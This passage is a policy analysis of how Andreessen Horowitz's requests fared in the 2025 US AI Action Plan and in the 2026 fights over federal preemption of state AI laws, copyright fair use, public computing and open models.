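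On 6 September, Perault and McCune were even more positive about the Plan. Perault praised its support for open source and its attempt to balance federal and state roles. He was most enthusiastic about retraining and labour-market monitoring, which he thought had received too little attention. He said the firm expected AI to be good for workers overall but could not be certain, so the government should watch for disruption and be ready to act.

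McCune valued the Plan mainly as a signal to Congress and foreign governments. He said the approach under Biden had been to "only focus on safety with a splash of innovation", and the aim now was to win while keeping people safe. He exaggerated the change. Biden's executive order had launched the computing programme for researchers that the Plan would expand, and Perault said in the same episode that support for open source had grown from the end of the Biden administration onwards.

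Neither man mentioned copyright, though the firm's filing had emphasized it. McCune said the firm's first priority for the coming months was federal preemption, which only Congress could fully deliver.

### Who else asked for the same things

The Plan's overlap with the submission is weaker evidence of a16z's influence because others made similar requests, as Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) showed in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study. They read 45 submissions closely, including those of sixteen large technology companies and four venture capital organisations. They also used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068 comments by type of respondent and by outlook, giving each comment up to two of six outlook labels, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate".

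After they discarded 485 comments as vague, unserious or off-topic, 16 remained from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society, which included individuals. Before the full run, they had compared Gemini's classifications with those of an OpenAI model. The two agreed on about 99% of respondent types and 85% of outlooks. The labels were therefore fairly consistent, but some could still be wrong because both models could make the same mistake.

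Carvão and colleagues found broad support for preemption across the industry. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation, Google asked the government to preempt state laws that affect frontier models, and Meta complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment". In its full filing, a16z wrote that the federal government "should take the lead" to give developers uniformity and certainty, which was milder than Google's request. Perault acknowledged in September that many companies' comments on the Plan had "core similarities", but said a16z would not oppose preemption just because large companies also wanted it.

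Open models had many supporters too. Meta called open-source AI the foundation of American leadership, and IBM and Cloudflare made similar arguments. Stanford HAI (2025), an AI institute that filed jointly with two other Stanford groups, put open innovation first among its four priorities. In July 2024, the Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open-weight models. On copyright, OpenAI wanted a strategy that "promotes the freedom to learn", as The American Bazaar reported, and Google also sought more accommodating rules on training data, according to All Global News' *AI Policy*. The drafters left copyright out of the plan despite requests from a16z, OpenAI and Google.

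Carvão and colleagues described venture capital firms as the most deregulatory part of the industry and called a16z's approach "purely deregulatory". That description is unfair because a16z also asked for public computing power and training programmes. They finished their study in June, before the Plan came out, so it can show what each group wanted but not whose comments the drafters used.

Unusual requests are a better test of influence, because a drafter is less likely to have found them elsewhere. a16z's most distinctive requests were the institute, the labelling jobs and the statements of interest, and none of them is in the Plan. Two other venture capital organisations had closer matches. True Ventures proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" for cybersecurity threats, and the Plan would establish a body with the same name. The General Catalyst Institute wanted investment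 in "AI Centers of Excellence", a phrase that also appears in the Plan. These matches do not prove influence, since other industries have had information sharing centres for decades and "center of excellence" is common in government documents.

Several respondents claimed some credit. Anthropic said many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and a wholesalers' trade association said the Plan reflected several of its proposals. Anthropic had asked for strong export controls and government testing of powerful models, neither of which a16z had requested in its summary. The Plan contained more than 90 actions, so organisations with very different aims could all find something they had asked for.

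The administration had also adopted the firm's main argument about competition before it received the submission. The AI Action Plan quotes Vice President JD Vance's 11 February speech in Paris, in which he said that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". a16z may have helped spread that idea in Republican circles, but its March filing cannot have been the source.

### The firm's links to the drafters

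Besides its public comment, the firm had personal connections to the White House. Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at a16z until shortly before he became OSTP's senior policy adviser on AI. Trump announced the appointment in December 2024 and said Krishnan would work closely with Sacks and help shape AI policy across the government. Andreessen said the same month that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, to help with the transition. Scott Kupor, a longtime a16z managing partner, became head of the federal personnel office in July 2025, too late to have had much effect on the Plan.

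Benedict Evans (2025), a technology analyst who once worked at a16z, attributed the change in policy to the advisers Trump had hired from startups and venture capital firms. If he is right, the firm's views could have reached the Plan through people who already held them, without anyone consulting the submission. Krishnan's move makes it more likely that a16z influenced the Plan, but less likely that it did so through the March filing.

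Wikipedia names Dean Ball, not Krishnan, as the primary staff drafter. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Plan came out of months of research, writing and collaboration across the government. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* notes that most of the recommendations involve several departments. Officials in any of them could have added or removed a passage.

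## What happened to the requests from August 2025 to December 2026

a16z had already put money behind federal preemption by the time McCune called it the firm's first priority. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The committee had $100 million, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments by the watchdog group the Midas Project. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed it. A year later, super PACs backed by Brockman and a16z were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026).

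### The executive order against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The attempt failed when party leaders left the measure out of the annual defence bill. By then, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the super PAC had chosen Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had written New York's AI safety law, as its main target for the 2026 elections.

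Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws lost access to federal broadband money that is not for building networks. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws.

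The order went much further than the Plan, which had only asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they awarded money, but it did not preempt any state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right, and the order could only make it more expensive for states to keep them.

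Johnston wrote that a16z "successfully pushed for" the order. The firm clearly wanted something like it, but Trump had already called for a single standard in July, so the push may not have changed his views much.

### What the firm offered Congress

In its federal roadmap, a16z proposed a statute under which Congress would regulate how companies develop models and states would police harmful use, as Perault had proposed in early 2025. The firm was now more specific about what states would keep. They could enforce their existing laws, hear lawsuits from people harmed by AI, and take the lead in fields such as insurance and education.

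The firm also accepted protections that it had not offered in its March 2025 summary:

- Children under 13 could use AI services only with a parent's consent.
- Providers that know a user is a teenager would have to give parents controls, such as usage limits, and tell the teenager that the system is neither human nor a licensed professional.
- Providers would need a protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm.
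- A federal office could test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for their ability to evade human control.

The testing proposal is a real change from March 2025, but the firm's offer on transparency was much smaller. Developers of base models, except less powerful ones, would publish "AI model facts": who built the model and when, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the inputs, outputs and languages it supports, and its licence terms. Most developers already publish nearly all of this. The list leaves out safety test results and the developer's plans for a model that turns out to be dangerous. If Congress enacted this version and displaced the stricter state laws, the public would learn less about the most powerful models than it does now.

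The firm also argued that AI adds no net cyber risk because it helps attackers and defenders alike. Helping both can still increase the risk, because an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and patch all of them, and many organisations patch slowly.

### The state laws at stake

Three states have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers,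 *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

All three laws regulate AI development, which a16z wants only Congress to regulate. But they are weak examples of the harm to startups that a16z warns about. New York's revenue threshold excludes almost every startup. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the three laws' transparency provisions substantially identical. It adds that xAI, one of a16z's investments, complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones framework" that covers its practices in general terms. This suggests the California law is easy to comply with,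 perhaps too easy.

### The argument that courts lack evidence

While Congress had not acted, opponents of state laws could still challenge them in court under the dormant Commerce Clause. In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault argued that judges are poorly equipped for such cases. They noted that legislators in 45 states had introduced over 1,500 AI-related bills by March, more than in all of 2025. Most bills never become law, so the count exaggerates the burden on companies.

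Their argument concerns *Pike* balancing, in which judges weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, usually without figures. In *Pike*, the Supreme Court called the state's requirement a "straightjacket" and its interest "minimal" without explaining how to measure either. A judge who has to guess may uphold a burdensome law that does little good or strike down a useful law that imposes little burden.

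They proposed that every state AI bill come with an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm it addresses and the alternatives its sponsors rejected. A government office would review each law that passed every six to twelve months. The White House's regulatory review office would analyse state laws flagged by the US attorney general or commerce secretary, and companies could report their compliance costs anonymously. The Justice Department would then present the findings to judges in statements of interest. State attorneys general could do the same, both in the state that passed the law and in states that bear its costs.

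The diagnosis is sound, but the remedy would probably help challengers more than states. A challenger has to show that a law's burden is clearly excessive, so a lack of evidence usually saves the law. Companies know their compliance costs and have a reason to estimate them high, while the disasters that a safety audit prevented are hard to count. The federal analyses would also come from an administration with a task force devoted to challenging state laws. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that better records could also protect a well-designed law.

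A test case had begun the week before they published, when xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI act, partly under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Justice Department sued as well. Colorado replaced the act before a court ruled on either suit. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a version based mainly on notices to consumers. It gave opponents of the original act much of what they wanted, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, although Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

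On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission tried another theory, voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, so the theory would matter only if a judge adopted it.

### Federal legislation in 2026

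The White House sent Congress its own recommendations on 20 March 2026 and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the document "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The politics changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, according to Bullock, and considered requiring companies to get a licence before deploying a frontier model. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

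On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists some of the affected laws, including AB 2013, California's law on training data, and the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

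The draft's division between development and use is essentially what a16z had asked for. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Independent auditors would check their work, and violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

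Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought the federal half of the draft was the best proposal yet, because it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks and license the auditors. Under Illinois's law, by contrast, the developer pays its auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors will be tempted to compete by being lenient. But he concluded that the preemption made the draft harmful on balance. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and courts might read it to cover far more than the three safety laws. He would have accepted a deal in which Congress preempted state rules only on subjects it regulated itself.

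The White House was pursuing a different bargain. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) described talks led by Senator Marsha Blackburn over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorised digital replicas of people. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) identified the problem that both efforts reflected, which is that preemption needs votes from both parties.

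Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the training-data summary it requires is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk. The bill would also require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on it before or at deployment. Safety frameworks and annual audits would apply only to developers with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously.

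This bill departs further from a16z's principles than the June draft did. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The firm is unlikely to welcome that power, since it wanted government to regulate the use of AI and leave development alone. But it might support the bill's spending thresholds, which would exempt nearly all of its smaller portfolio companies.

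*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stand. That would defeat the firm's main purpose, a single national standard, because developers would have to follow any stricter rules in California or New York as well as the federal ones.

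At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a statute to preempt state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. California's safety law remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's were about to take effect.

### The Justice Department's brief on copyright

The firm did much better on copyright. In February 2026, *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) restated the firm's case as a "freedom to learn", meaning that anyone who can lawfully read a work should be free to analyse it, with or without a machine. Perault accepted that developers should not bypass paywalls and that publishers should be able to sue over outputs that infringe their work. He also supported licences for material that is not public, and voluntary signals for websites to state their preferences about AI. But he opposed letting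 a website's terms of service forbid copying that fair use allows.

His definition of lawful access includes works "found publicly available online", but he did not explain how a developer should treat pirated books, which are often available that way.

On 1 September the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI, nearly eighteen months after a16z had asked for such filings. The cases, which include one from the *New York Times*, are before Judge Sidney Stein. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler picked out four main arguments:

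1. Courts should judge training separately from outputs. If a model reproduces a protected article, the remedy should address that output.
2. Training is highly transformative, because the developer copies text to find patterns in language and not to offer the text to readers.
3. The commercial purpose of a model should count for less when the use is transformative and does not show protected expression to the public.
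4. Market harm requires a substitute for the protected work. Competition from new works in the same genre is not enough.

The second and fourth arguments correspond to two of the three reasons a16z suggested in March 2025. The department was more careful than the firm about market harm. a16z had said that training poses no risk to the market for the original, whereas the department argued that the most commonly alleged kind of harm does not count in law. The firm's remaining reason, that training uses no more data than necessary, is not among the four arguments.

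The department came closest to a16z's position in its policy argument. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), it warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and called the resulting barriers "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". a16z had made the same point about big companies in 2023 and complained of "legacy media companies" in its submission. The argument is odd in this case because the defendant is one of the companies best able to pay.

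The department contradicted the Copyright Office, which had released a pre-publication version of a report on AI training in May 2025. The office treated fair use as a matter of degree that depends on where the developer got the works, what the model is for, what it produces and whether licences are available. Noncommercial research would often qualify. Copying expressive works from pirate sites to produce competing content probably would not, especially if the developer could have bought a licence. The office also accepted the theory of market dilution, under which a flood of machine-written works can harm authors even if none of them copies a protected passage.

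The Trump administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, soon after the report came out. She sued, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in her post while the case continued. In a footnote to its brief, the Justice Department said that her view does not "warrant deference" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

The market dilution theory matters most to publishers. Albanese, who edits the trade publication Publishing Perspectives, pointed out that it is at the centre of their recent lawsuits against Google and Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria had endorsed the theory in a June 2025 case, although Meta won. The Justice Department called the theory "deeply flawed".

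Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agreed with the department. He argued that copyright protects expression and does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria had also discussed dilution without hearing the parties' arguments on it, and did not need the theory to decide the case. Sag's support was predictable, because he has long defended this view and had made a similar argument in a brief in the Thomson Reuters appeal. But he thought the department could have explained better why licensing cannot cover the billions of works that a frontier model needs. The department took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible, even though infeasibility was a16z's central objection to licences in 2023.

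The most vulnerable part of the brief is its separation of training from outputs. Developers train models to produce text, so a judge might reasonably count the market effect of that text as an effect of training. Sag called the brief a huge victory for OpenAI but noted that the judge is free to ignore it. It reached Stein three days before the deadline for either side to ask him to decide the case without a trial. The brief leaves some claims against developers intact, including those over pirated sources and outputs that closely copy a protected work.

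### Computing power and open models

a16z repeated its request for a National AI Competitiveness Institute in its federal roadmap, its December 2025 filing and Perault's copyright paper. In the filing, the most detailed of the three, the firm proposed putting the institute's roughly 10,000 advanced chips at public universities or national laboratories, where academics, students, nonprofits and startups could use them at an affordable price. Perault added that the institute could manage a collection of public data for AI training.

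Congress showed more interest in the existing alternative, the National AI Research Resource, which the Plan had proposed to expand. The June draft had a section on that programme. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill, has no section on shared computing, so it does not include the firm's institute.

On open models, the firm mainly needed the government to leave developers alone. The greatest threat to that came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a closed model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explained that Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public. Public releases later resumed, and Anthropic (November 2026) announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

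The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied with the Fable order in the same way, so a government worried about an open-weight model would have to act before its release. The Plan had let developers decide whether to release their models, but the order shows how quickly officials can restrict a model that alarms them.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), argued that Andreessen and Horowitz had supported Trump for access and power rather than for his AI policy. He quoted a July 2024 podcast in which they complained that Biden would not meet them. The complaint shows that they cared about access, but they also discussed AI policy at length in the same episode. Horowitz said that government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation", and compared regulating earlier to banning cars because someone might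 build one that nobody could control.

Mythos and the Fable order arguably met that condition. By then the firm had become somewhat more open to regulating frontier models, accepting federal testing and basic disclosure in its roadmap. It did not propose giving any agency the power to stop a release.
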